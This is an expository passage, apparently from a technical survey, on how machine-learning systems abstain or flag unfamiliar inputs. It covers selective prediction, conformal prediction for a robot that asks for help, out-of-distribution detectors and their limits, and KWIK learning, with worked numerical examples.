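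Kamath and colleagues also tested whether training on unanswerable questions would teach a model to decline questions it was likely to get wrong. They trained a model on a version of SQuAD that includes questions whose passage contains no answer, and its selective prediction barely changed. A model can still get an answerable question wrong, so its confidence has to reflect its own chance of error.

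These coverage figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Kamath and colleagues used the answers to the test questions to find the best threshold for each figure. In practice, an operator would have to choose the threshold in advance.

Although BERT is now mainly of historical interest as a language model, the experiment is still a clear test of abstention because the source of every question was known. Qwen3-14B, a much larger open-weight model, shows a similar pattern. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) asked it short factual questions without giving it a passage. Their scoring rule is equivalent to Chow's. For a threshold τ, a right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and abstaining scores zero, so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds τ.

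Terven and colleagues compared two ways of deciding whether to show an answer. One asked the model whether its answer was true and adjusted the resulting probability using 500 labelled questions. The other used a selector, a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 of the original model's answers, each marked right or wrong. On trivia questions like those in its training, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate on answered questions from 23.0% to 14.5%. They then applied both methods to another question set, NQ-Open, without refitting them. The selector still beat the model's own adjusted confidence, but its average score was below zero, so a system that never answered would have done better. They also tried using rewards to teach the model itself to abstain, but this brought no consistent gains.

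### A robot that asks for help

A question-answering system that declines leaves the user to look elsewhere, but a robot can narrow down the possibilities and ask a person to choose. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, KnowNo, built at Princeton and Google DeepMind. In the main example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

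A language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds a fifth option for "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability. KnowNo uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns such scores into a set of options with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. Suppose the user accepts a failure rate of ε = 0.2 and has nine earlier scenarios in which the right plan is known:

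1. For each scenario, record the probability that the model gave to the right plan. Say these are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.10.
2. Subtract each from 1 to get a score that is high when the model did badly: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.90.
3. With N scenarios, find the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, counting from the lowest. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.65.
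4. In a new scenario, keep every plan whose probability is at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

If the model gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl and 0.40 to the metal one, both plans stay in the set, and the robot asks which bowl the person means. If it gives 0.80 to the plastic bowl, only that plan remains, and the robot carries it out.

The guarantee comes from counting. Put the new scenario together with the nine old ones. If nothing distinguishes it from them, its score is equally likely to hold any of the ten places in the ranking (ignoring ties). The set omits the right plan only when the new score is above 0.65, which puts it in ninth or tenth place, and the chance of that is 2 in 10. In general,

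P(right plan is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

Statisticians call this probability "coverage" too, but it differs from the share of inputs that a system answers, so *conformal coverage* is a clearer name here. If the person always answers correctly, conformal coverage of 80% means the robot settles on the right plan at least 80% of the time.

The guarantee holds even if the language model's probabilities are poor. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios. In an office kitchen with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of scenarios. Without help, it was right 62% of the time. When they ran the planner with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, it still met the target but needed help in 86% of scenarios.

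This guarantee covers only the choice of plan. In the kitchen, the robot completed 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee is also an average over all scenarios, including those in which a person stepped in. A target of 85% allows 15 wrong choices in 100 scenarios. If the robot asks for help in 67 of them and all 15 wrong choices fall among the other 33, 45% of its unassisted choices are wrong and the guarantee still holds. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound is stricter in this respect, because it applies only to the inputs that the model answers.

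### When the new situation is different

The counting argument requires the old and new scenarios to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition, but scenarios from a new home with unfamiliar appliances may not. If the model gives the right plan less than 0.35 in half of the scenarios in such a home, the set omits the right plan half the time, although the user was promised one time in five. The robot will not necessarily ask for help more often, either. If the model gives 0.90 to a single wrong plan, the set contains only that plan and the robot carries it out. The threshold comes entirely from the old scenarios, and the method does not test whether the new scenario resembles them.

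*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set alarm thresholds for a two-armed robot. It acknowledges that the method's guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment, because hardware wears, sensors drift and surroundings change.

Recent work replaces exchangeability with other assumptions, one of which is that the shift is small. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if this distance is at most ρ, a guarantee of 1 − α falls no lower than 1 − α − ρ. For example, an 80% guarantee becomes 70% when ρ = 0.1. If the new scenarios are of a kind never seen before, ρ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The user also has to know ρ, which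 is hard to estimate without labelled examples from the new setting.

Another approach uses unlabelled examples from the new setting. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects, calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. With the ordinary method, all 16 language models fell well short of the 90% coverage target on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half. The paper's remedy trains a classifier to distinguish the two subjects' questions. When setting the threshold, it then gives more weight to calibration questions that look more like the new subject's. This raised median coverage for every model, with the largest gains where the ordinary method had done worst.

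The remedy works if the model does about equally well on questions with similar meanings. If its performance changes abruptly between subjects, the old questions contain little information about the new ones, however the method weights them. The remedy also makes the prediction sets larger. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) also reports larger sets, using a method for image classifiers that assumes access to unlabelled images from the new setting and a limit on how far each class has shifted. For a robot like KnowNo's, larger sets would mean more questions to the user.

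Designers can also try to produce the missing data. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a planner that generates synthetic examples of the new environment and calibrates with them, which works to the extent that the generator captures how the environment varies. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a system that adjusts when it abstains during use, and tests it by switching from one collection of questions to another. The system needs feedback on its answers, so it can correct itself only after some mistakes. That may be acceptable for trivia, but less so when a mistake could put a metal bowl in a microwave. Some learners with much more restricted tasks have guarantees that hold for arbitrary test inputs.

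A designer who has labelled examples from the new setting can calibrate on those and needs none of these assumptions. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (November 2026) tests a conformal method that selects promising drug-like molecules while limiting the share of false hits. That share exceeded the target at every level when the calibration molecules had core structures, or *scaffolds*, familiar from the training data, but was consistent with the target when their scaffolds were new. When a model abstained on its most uncertain predictions, it tended to decline molecules whose neighbours had widely varying measurements, more than molecules with new scaffolds. Conformal calibration did not change this, because it widened every prediction interval by the same amount and so kept the same ranking. A chemist who wants to know which molecules are unlike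 the training data therefore needs a separate measure of novelty.

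## Detectors that flag inputs unlike the training data

A novelty detector scores each input by how unlike the training data it is, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Designers usually have only familiar data to build the detector with. Most detectors compute the score from a classifier's confidence, its internal features, or a separate model of familiar inputs. Some designers also train the system on a stand-in collection of unfamiliar examples.

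### Low confidence as a warning

The simplest score comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A classifier already gives every label a probability. The detector takes the largest one, the *maximum softmax probability*, and treats a low value as a sign of novelty:

s(x) = 1 − maxᵧ p(y|x)

According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the same paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection".

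Researchers usually compare detectors by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Suppose three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD images score 0.3 and 0.5. The OOD image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

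Hendrycks and Gimpel used the confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10 to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, with an AUROC of 0.95. Another of their networks, trained on handwritten digits, had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. The AUROC was still 0.90, because the network was usually even more confident on real digits. Confidence can therefore be far too high and still help separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The separation was worse when the two were more similar. For a program that labels parts of speech in news articles, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on blogs, whose style is closer to that of news.

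AUROC does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If one input in a thousand is OOD, the detector will flag nine OOD inputs and about 500 familiar ones among 10,000 inputs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. For this reason, many studies also fix a threshold, typically the one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and count how many OOD inputs the detector also accepts.

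### Distance from familiar features

A classifier can be very confident about an input that resembles nothing it has seen, so long as the input lies far from the boundary between two labels. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measured distance inside the network. Just before its last layer, a classifier represents each image as a list of numbers, called *features*. The method averages the features f(x) of the training images in each class c to get a class mean μ_c. It also computes one matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that describes how the features vary around those means. The score of a new image is its *Mahalanobis distance* (here squared) to the nearest class:

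M(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The matrix makes the distance relative to normal variation. Suppose two features are independent, and familiar images vary around their class mean with a standard deviation of 3 in the first and 1 in the second. An image that differs from the mean by 3 in only the first feature scores (3/3)² = 1, while one that differs by 3 in only the second scores (3/1)² = 9.

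Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as the OOD data. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the maximum softmax probability detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis distance detected 55%. Two refinements raised the Mahalanobis figure to 96%. One combines the distances from several layers of the network. The other shifts each image slightly towards its nearest class before measuring the distance, which widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

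### Density models that prefer the wrong images

Both of these scores come from a classifier. A more direct approach is to train a model that estimates the probability density of the inputs, p(x), and to reject any input whose density is low. This idea dates back at least to 1994, and Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested it in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a model that computes densities exactly, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, but it gave images of house numbers a higher density than the CIFAR-10 images.

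Density is reported in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits and the images of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also assigned higher density to handwritten digits, at 1.83 bits against 2.96 for clothing. Two other kinds of density model behaved the same way, and averaging five separately trained Glow models barely changed the result. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

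Glow converts an image into simple noise, and part of its density measures how much this conversion stretches or shrinks the space around the image. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version in which the stretching was the same for every image, and the house numbers still received higher densities. Differences in stretching, which at first seemed to explain the result, therefore can't fully account for it.

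Their final explanation is that house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. For a one-dimensional example, suppose a model correctly learns that its training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average log density of that data is −1.42. A foreign dataset with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 lies closer to the peak and averages −1.04. Nalisnick and colleagues tested the explanation by greying images to reduce their variation, and the density rose. Their mathematical argument is an approximation and covers only the version of Glow with constant stretching, so the effect may have further causes in other models.

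A better density model is therefore not necessarily a better detector. Li and colleagues give the example of a model of pet photographs that covers 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the photographs show dogs, an average dog breed is 100 times rarer than an average cat breed, so a perfectly accurate model would rate a dog as much more suspicious than a cat. That doesn't help a user who wants to detect things that are not pets. The user needs the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine.

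A common fix is to test whether an input is typical rather than whether its density is high. In a bell-shaped distribution with 10,000 independent dimensions of variance 1, almost every sampled point lies about 100 units from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre. A test based on distance from the centre would therefore flag the central point, but a test based on the average of the 10,000 coordinates would not, because that average is close to zero for almost every sampled point. Li and colleagues conclude that the designer still has to choose which properties make an input typical.

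### Showing the model examples of other data

In outlier exposure, the designer makes part of that choice by supplying examples. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a second term to a classifier's training loss:

E_in[−log p(y|x)] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k|x′)]

The first term is the usual loss on a familiar image x with label y. The second applies to an image x′ from the auxiliary set and is smallest when the classifier gives all K labels equal probability. With two labels, the second term is 2.31 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.69 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. The weight λ was 0.5 for images.

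For small photographs, the auxiliary set came from 80 million images gathered from the web. The test outliers came from other collections, so none of them appeared in the classifier's training. The table shows the effect on the maximum softmax probability. False alarms are the share of familiar images that the detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of the outliers.

| Familiar data | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
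|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.980 | 1.000 | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.665 | 0.906 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The house-number classifier, trained with natural photographs as outliers, could also detect some quite different outliers, such as emojis. Variety in the auxiliary set seems to matter, because when Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. The method also works on text, and *AP-OOD* (2026) adapts it to models that generate text, for which a large collection of web pages can serve as the auxiliary set.

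Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight λ so that accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. Li and colleagues used the same weight with a different auxiliary set and trained the network from scratch. In their experiment, accuracy fell on both familiar and shifted images. They also trained a classifier to tell keyboards from porcupines, with an extra "other" class whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. It put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes.

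### What a classifier has no reason to learn

These results fit a general objection that Li and colleagues raise against detectors built on classifiers. A classifier learns whatever separates its own classes. A detector can use the classifier's confidence to test whether the choice of label is uncertain, or its features to test whether they are unusual, but neither is the same as testing whether the input comes from a different distribution.

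In their clearest demonstration, they trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, and then tested it on dogs. The network classified the three familiar classes with 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from them with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Fur, legs and a face are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have them too. Confidence can fail in the same way. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it did real trucks.

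A network with only three classes is easy to criticize, so Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. To find out how much of the failure comes from the features and how much from the way detectors use them, they trained an *oracle* for each network. The oracle is a simple linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and OOD features, which no real detector has. If even the oracle confuses the two groups, the information needed to separate them is probably missing from the features. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from outside the thousand classes, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95 even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. Li and colleagues call the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a more flexible oracle might extract more from the same features.

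The larger problem for the big networks was that detectors had no way to identify the useful features. When Li and colleagues used OOD examples to select the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. A simple calculation shows why irrelevant directions do so much harm. Suppose the features have 512 independent directions, each following a bell curve with variance 1 in familiar images, and an unfamiliar class differs from a familiar one by three standard deviations in just one of them. A detector using only that direction could catch about 85% of the unfamiliar images with 5% false alarms. The squared distance over all 512 directions averages 512 for familiar images, with a standard deviation of 32, and the unfamiliar class adds only 9 to that average. A detector using the full distance would catch about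 9% of the unfamiliar images at the same false-alarm rate.

The useful directions also differ from one kind of OOD data to another. The 32 directions that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD images made detection significantly worse for textures and for images of plants and animals from a nature collection. A designer who does not know what kind of OOD data to expect therefore cannot choose the right features in advance.

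Li and colleagues extend the argument to ensembles and other methods that measure disagreement among plausible models. As familiar data accumulate, the plausible models converge, and the disagreement that should signal novelty disappears. When they tested this on airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a single trainable layer on top of fixed features, detection got worse with more data. But familiar data do not always determine every parameter. In Young's example of the hidden bit, no amount of A-inputs makes plausible models agree about B-inputs, so a learner that tracked its uncertainty correctly would still flag B-inputs.

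### How much better detectors can help

*Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, limits the title's claim to supervised classifiers. The demonstrations are not all on image classifiers. In one, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another and was right 96% of the time on familiar data. A threshold on its maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted 96% of the pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions. However, SNLI uses the same labels as the training data, so its pairs still have right answers, and flagging them all could do more harm than good.

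Some detectors appear to fail because the test is faulty. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, examined a detector for scanned documents with an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as the OOD class, although the model had trained on memos and the detector had used them as examples of familiar documents. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Balachandran also cites earlier work that found the opposite fault in popular image benchmarks, where most pictures in some supposedly OOD sets contained familiar objects.

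Correcting the tests did not remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe. In 19 corrected settings, Balachandran found that a classifier given labelled OOD examples reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and that no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it. An audit of 24 standard benchmark pairs found no sign of the memo problem in 23, and Balachandran attributes the exception to two datasets that are hard to tell apart.

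Better methods can close part of the gap. Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* traced some failures of the Mahalanobis distance to large differences in the lengths of feature vectors, and reduced them by scaling every vector to the same length. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a test whose OOD images come from ImageNet's own validation set, Mahalanobis-type scores were the best of 21 detectors for six of eight networks, but their lead was small. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, every combination of network and detector accepted most of the OOD images.

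The same study tested models that match images to written labels. Adding a list of words for things outside the familiar classes improved detection by 1.4 to 8.7 percentage points for six of the eight models, and the choice of words appeared to be crucial. This supports Li and colleagues' diagnosis, since the improvement came from giving the detector information about what might lie outside those classes.

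### What can be learned from familiar data alone

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024), which extends results first published in 2022, proves that no algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs in several settings. It uses the standard theory of *probably approximately correct* learning, in which a task is learnable if an algorithm, given enough data, gets close to the best achievable error with high probability. The paper derives a condition that any learnable detection problem must satisfy and uses it to prove the impossibility results.

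This can happen when OOD inputs overlap with familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of the inputs in use are OOD. If the OOD inputs lie between 2 and 3, a detector that accepts everything from 0 to 1 makes no errors. If they lie between 0 and 0.5, the same detector accepts every OOD input and is wrong half the time. A detector that accepts only inputs between 0.5 and 1 is wrong a quarter of the time in both cases, so it is better in the second case but worse in the first. The training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can choose the best detector in each.

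Fang points out that some of the conditions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in more realistic settings. In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) treat clear separation between familiar and OOD data as the main practical requirement.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, replace uniform learnability with a weaker requirement, non-uniform learnability. *Uniform* learnability requires one amount of data that is enough for every problem in a class, while *non-uniform* learnability lets the amount depend on the problem. For example, suppose a detector accepts anything within a distance r of a training example, and every OOD input is at least a distance g from all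 familiar ones. The detector works if r is smaller than g and there are enough examples to put one within r of every familiar input. The number of examples needed grows without limit as the gap g shrinks, so these problems are learnable only in the non-uniform sense. Garov and Chaudhuri show that the weaker requirement turns several negative results into positive ones, and they provide the algorithms. An engineer who does not know the size of the gap still cannot tell whether a given training set is large enough.

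### A drift towards a default answer

A network may also become cautious on unfamiliar inputs without any detector. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards one constant answer. That answer is close to the *optimal constant solution*, the best prediction f that a network could make without looking at the input:

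f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

Here L is the training loss and the yᵢ are the N training labels. For an ordinary classifier, f* is the set of label frequencies, so with ten equally common classes each entry is 10%.

Kang and colleagues tested networks trained on eight datasets, which included photographs, pictures of skin lesions and product reviews. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a small model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the small model could do this, the closer the networks' outputs tended to be to the constant. The pattern held for three training losses and for both convolutional networks and transformers. It also held for networks that predict a number together with a margin of error, whose margins widened on unfamiliar inputs. If the outputs had merely been shrinking towards zero, the margins would have narrowed.

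Each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights and adds a fixed number called a *bias*. Features from unfamiliar images line up less well with the weights than features from training images do, so their signal fades from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the biases alone produced something close to the optimal constant solution. They support this explanation with a theoretical analysis of a simplified network.

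A designer can choose a training loss whose constant solution is cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible choice, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. On an unfamiliar input, the predicted reward for every label drifts towards −3.5 while the prediction for abstaining stays at 0, so the network abstains. On a familiar input, it answers when its chance of being right is above 80%, as Chow's rule requires. Kang and colleagues report that this simple strategy works surprisingly well.

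How cautious the default is depends on the rewards and the labels. In a clinic where 90% of patients are healthy, answering "healthy" without looking at the photograph has an expected reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5. A network that drifted towards its constant solution would therefore call unfamiliar patients healthy. If the reward for missing a disease were −20 instead of −4, the expected reward would be −1.1 and the network would abstain.

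Kang and colleagues mostly studied covariate shifts, in which a right answer still exists, and they do not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs. It did not occur for *adversarial* inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network. It should also be weak in cases like the dogs that looked like cats, because features that overlap with familiar ones line up with the weights and keep their strength. The two findings are compatible because the drift gives some protection against inputs that the network's features represent poorly, but little against an unfamiliar class that shares the features the network relies on.

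### Detectors can fail under shift too

A detector's class means, feature directions and threshold all come from a particular training set, so a shift in the inputs can make both the detector and the classifier less reliable. For example, a new camera might make every photograph look unusual and set off constant false alarms. Detection also depends on details of training that designers may not be monitoring. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 networks that share one architecture but were trained differently, using 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets. The networks' accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict how well the detectors worked.

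A second detector could check whether the first is reliable on a given input, but the second detector's reliability would also need checking. It would help only if it failed in different circumstances from the first, and the five Glow models all made the same error of assigning higher likelihoods to house numbers. Detectors attached to game-playing agents have the same problem.

Updating the detector during use does not avoid the regress either. Some detectors continually store the inputs they score as most likely to be OOD and use them as OOD examples. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes how this can fail when OOD inputs are rare and arrive in bursts. During a stretch with no OOD inputs, the detector stores unusual in-distribution inputs, and then gives similar inputs higher OOD scores. In these conditions, the detectors' AUROC was 0.163 lower with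 updating than without it. A stricter test for adding examples to the store prevented this drop.

Engineers can limit the regress by including checks that do not rely on learned features, such as the runway monitor that compares an aircraft's position with its approved operating conditions. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain why a safety case needs both these checks and ones that use learned features. A Chinese road sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but the car's sign detector may never have learned it. A check on the car's location would deal with most foreign signs, but only a comparison with the training data could reveal the rare European one.

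Even a correct alert does not determine what the system should do next. Flehmig and colleagues argue that an alert alone does not show the consequences of a new input, since the system may be handling it well. They propose also showing a human operator information about the system's internal workings, so that the operator can decide whether to trigger a fallback. They have not yet tested this design, and it depends on the operator having enough time to understand the information.

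## Learners that must answer correctly or say "I don't know"

Most guarantees for thresholds and prediction sets assume that later inputs resemble the ones used for fitting. Learning theorists have also studied a stricter requirement, in which the inputs can be anything and the learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know". It may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) called this *KWIK learning*, after the initials of their paper's title, *Knows What It Knows*, and gave algorithms that achieve it for several simple tasks.

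### The protocol

Before a run begins, the learner receives a *hypothesis class* H, which is a set of functions from inputs to outputs. It also receives an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The environment secretly picks a target function h* from H, and then the following steps repeat:

1. The environment chooses an input x. It may choose whichever input is hardest for the learner.
2. The learner gives an answer or replies "I don't know".
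3. An answer must be within ε of the true output h*(x). One worse answer makes the whole run a failure.
4. After an "I don't know", the learner observes the true output, or a noisy version of it.

A run may fail with probability at most δ. The total number of "I don't know" replies must stay below a bound B(ε, δ), which should ideally grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Without this bound, a learner that never answered would meet the definition.

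KWIK learning combines elements of two older frameworks. In probably approximately correct learning, the learner studies labelled examples and then answers on new inputs from the same fixed distribution. In mistake-bound learning, an adversary chooses the inputs, and the learner must always answer. It receives the correct label whenever it is wrong, and its total number of mistakes is bounded, but the last one could come at any time. KWIK learning allows adversarial inputs but forbids mistakes. This suits agents because their actions affect what they encounter next, so their inputs do not come from a fixed distribution.

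### Prices the data settle and prices they leave open

Li, Littman and Walsh introduce the idea with an agent that travels through a network. Each edge has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The agent has crossed an edge with features [1,1,1], which cost 3, and one with features [1,0,0], which cost 1.

The learner has seen that the edge [1,1,1] costs 3 and the edge [1,0,0] costs 1. It has never crossed an edge with features [0,1,1], but [0,1,1] = [1,1,1] − [1,0,0], so the cost must be 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the weights are. No linear combination of the two observed edges produces [0,0,1]. The weights [1,2,0] and [1,0,2] both fit the observations exactly but give this edge costs of 0 and 2. A KWIK learner therefore answers "2" for [0,1,1] and "I don't know" for [0,0,1].

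Ordinary regression would settle on one set of weights, and a natural choice is [1,1,1], which also fits both observations and gives [0,0,1] a cost of 1. The true weights are [1,2,0], so the edge actually has a cost of 0. An agent that plans with the regression estimate can keep taking its usual route and never find this out.

Each time the learner says "I don't know", it adds an edge to its data whose features are not a linear combination of the features of earlier edges. With d features there can be at most d such edges. Here d is three, so the learner declines at most three times. If the observed costs are noisy, the bound rises to roughly d³/ε⁴, where ε is the allowed prediction error.

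A detector that compares inputs with past examples could flag either unseen edge. The KWIK learner says "I don't know" only when the data don't determine the answer.

### Ruling out hypotheses

The *enumeration algorithm* can learn any finite hypothesis class H if the observations contain no noise. It keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit everything observed so far. For each input, it computes the output of every hypothesis on the list. If the outputs all agree, it gives that answer. If they disagree, it says "I don't know", observes the true output, and deletes every hypothesis that predicted something else. This deletes at least one hypothesis each time and never the target, so the learner says "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times.

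One of the paper's examples is a bar with one instigator and one peacemaker among its regulars. A fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker. If the regulars are Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six hypotheses about who plays which part. When all three come, every hypothesis predicts a quiet night, so the learner can answer at once. When only Ann and Bob come, there will be a fight only if Cal is the peacemaker, so the learner says "I don't know". If a fight does break out, Cal must be the peacemaker. That leaves two hypotheses, and both predict a quiet night when only Ann and Cal come, so the learner can now answer for that pair without having seen them together. A night with Ann alone would show whether she or Bob is the instigator.

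With ten regulars there are 90 hypotheses, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 89 times. A learner that only memorised the outcome for each group might need to see all 1,024 groups.

Noise makes even a single unknown number expensive. Suppose the learner must state a coin's probability of heads to within ε. It replies "I don't know" T times, sees one toss each time, and then answers with the share of heads. A standard inequality for averages gives the number of tosses that is enough:

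T ≥ (1 / 2ε²) ln(2/δ)

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 50 × ln 40 ≈ 184.4, so the learner declines 185 times. Halving ε raises the number to 738, while dividing δ by ten raises it only to 300.

Learners like this one can be parts of larger learners. A *Markov decision process*, the standard model of an agent's surroundings, has a set of states and a set of actions. Taking an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, which is like the bias of a coin. Ten states and four actions give 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 coins. To keep the chance of any error to at most 0.05, the designer allows each coin a failure probability of 0.05/400, which raises the number of tosses per coin from 185 to 485.

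### Unknown as an invitation or a warning

KWIK learning grew out of research on exploration in *reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. An earlier algorithm called Rmax marks each part of the agent's surroundings as known or unknown and steers the agent toward the unknown parts. In the network, such an agent provisionally assumes that the unknown edge [0,0,1] costs nothing, which makes a route through it attractive. On each trip, the agent either takes a cheapest route or learns the cost of an edge that it could not work out from earlier observations, so it takes a needlessly expensive route at most d times.

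A cautious agent would respond to the same "unknown" by assuming the worst. If the edge might be a collapsed bridge, this keeps the agent safe, whereas assuming zero cost would send it straight there. However, the cautious agent may then never learn that the edge has zero cost.

The protocol requires that the learner receive the true output after each "don't know", but it does not specify whether that output comes from a visit or from a mentor. The bound B limits the number of risky visits in the first case and the number of questions in the second.

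### The cost of never being wrong

Some rules are easy to learn if the learner may make a few mistakes but impractical to learn if it may make none. A *conjunction* of n yes-or-no variables is a rule such as "the door opens if switch 1 is on and switch 3 is off". A learner that may make mistakes predicts "closed" until the door first opens. The switch settings at that moment rule out half of the possible requirements, and each later mistake rules out at least one more, so the learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes. Li, Littman and Walsh state that a KWIK learner may need to say "I don't know" a number of times that grows at least in proportion to 2^(n/2).

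Suppose, in an extreme case, that exactly one setting of 20 switches opens the door. Each failed setting rules out only itself, so a KWIK learner may have to reply "I don't know" 1,048,575 times. A learner allowed one mistake can predict "closed" every time until it is wrong, which reveals the combination. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum use this class of rules in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* to argue for relaxing the ban on mistakes.

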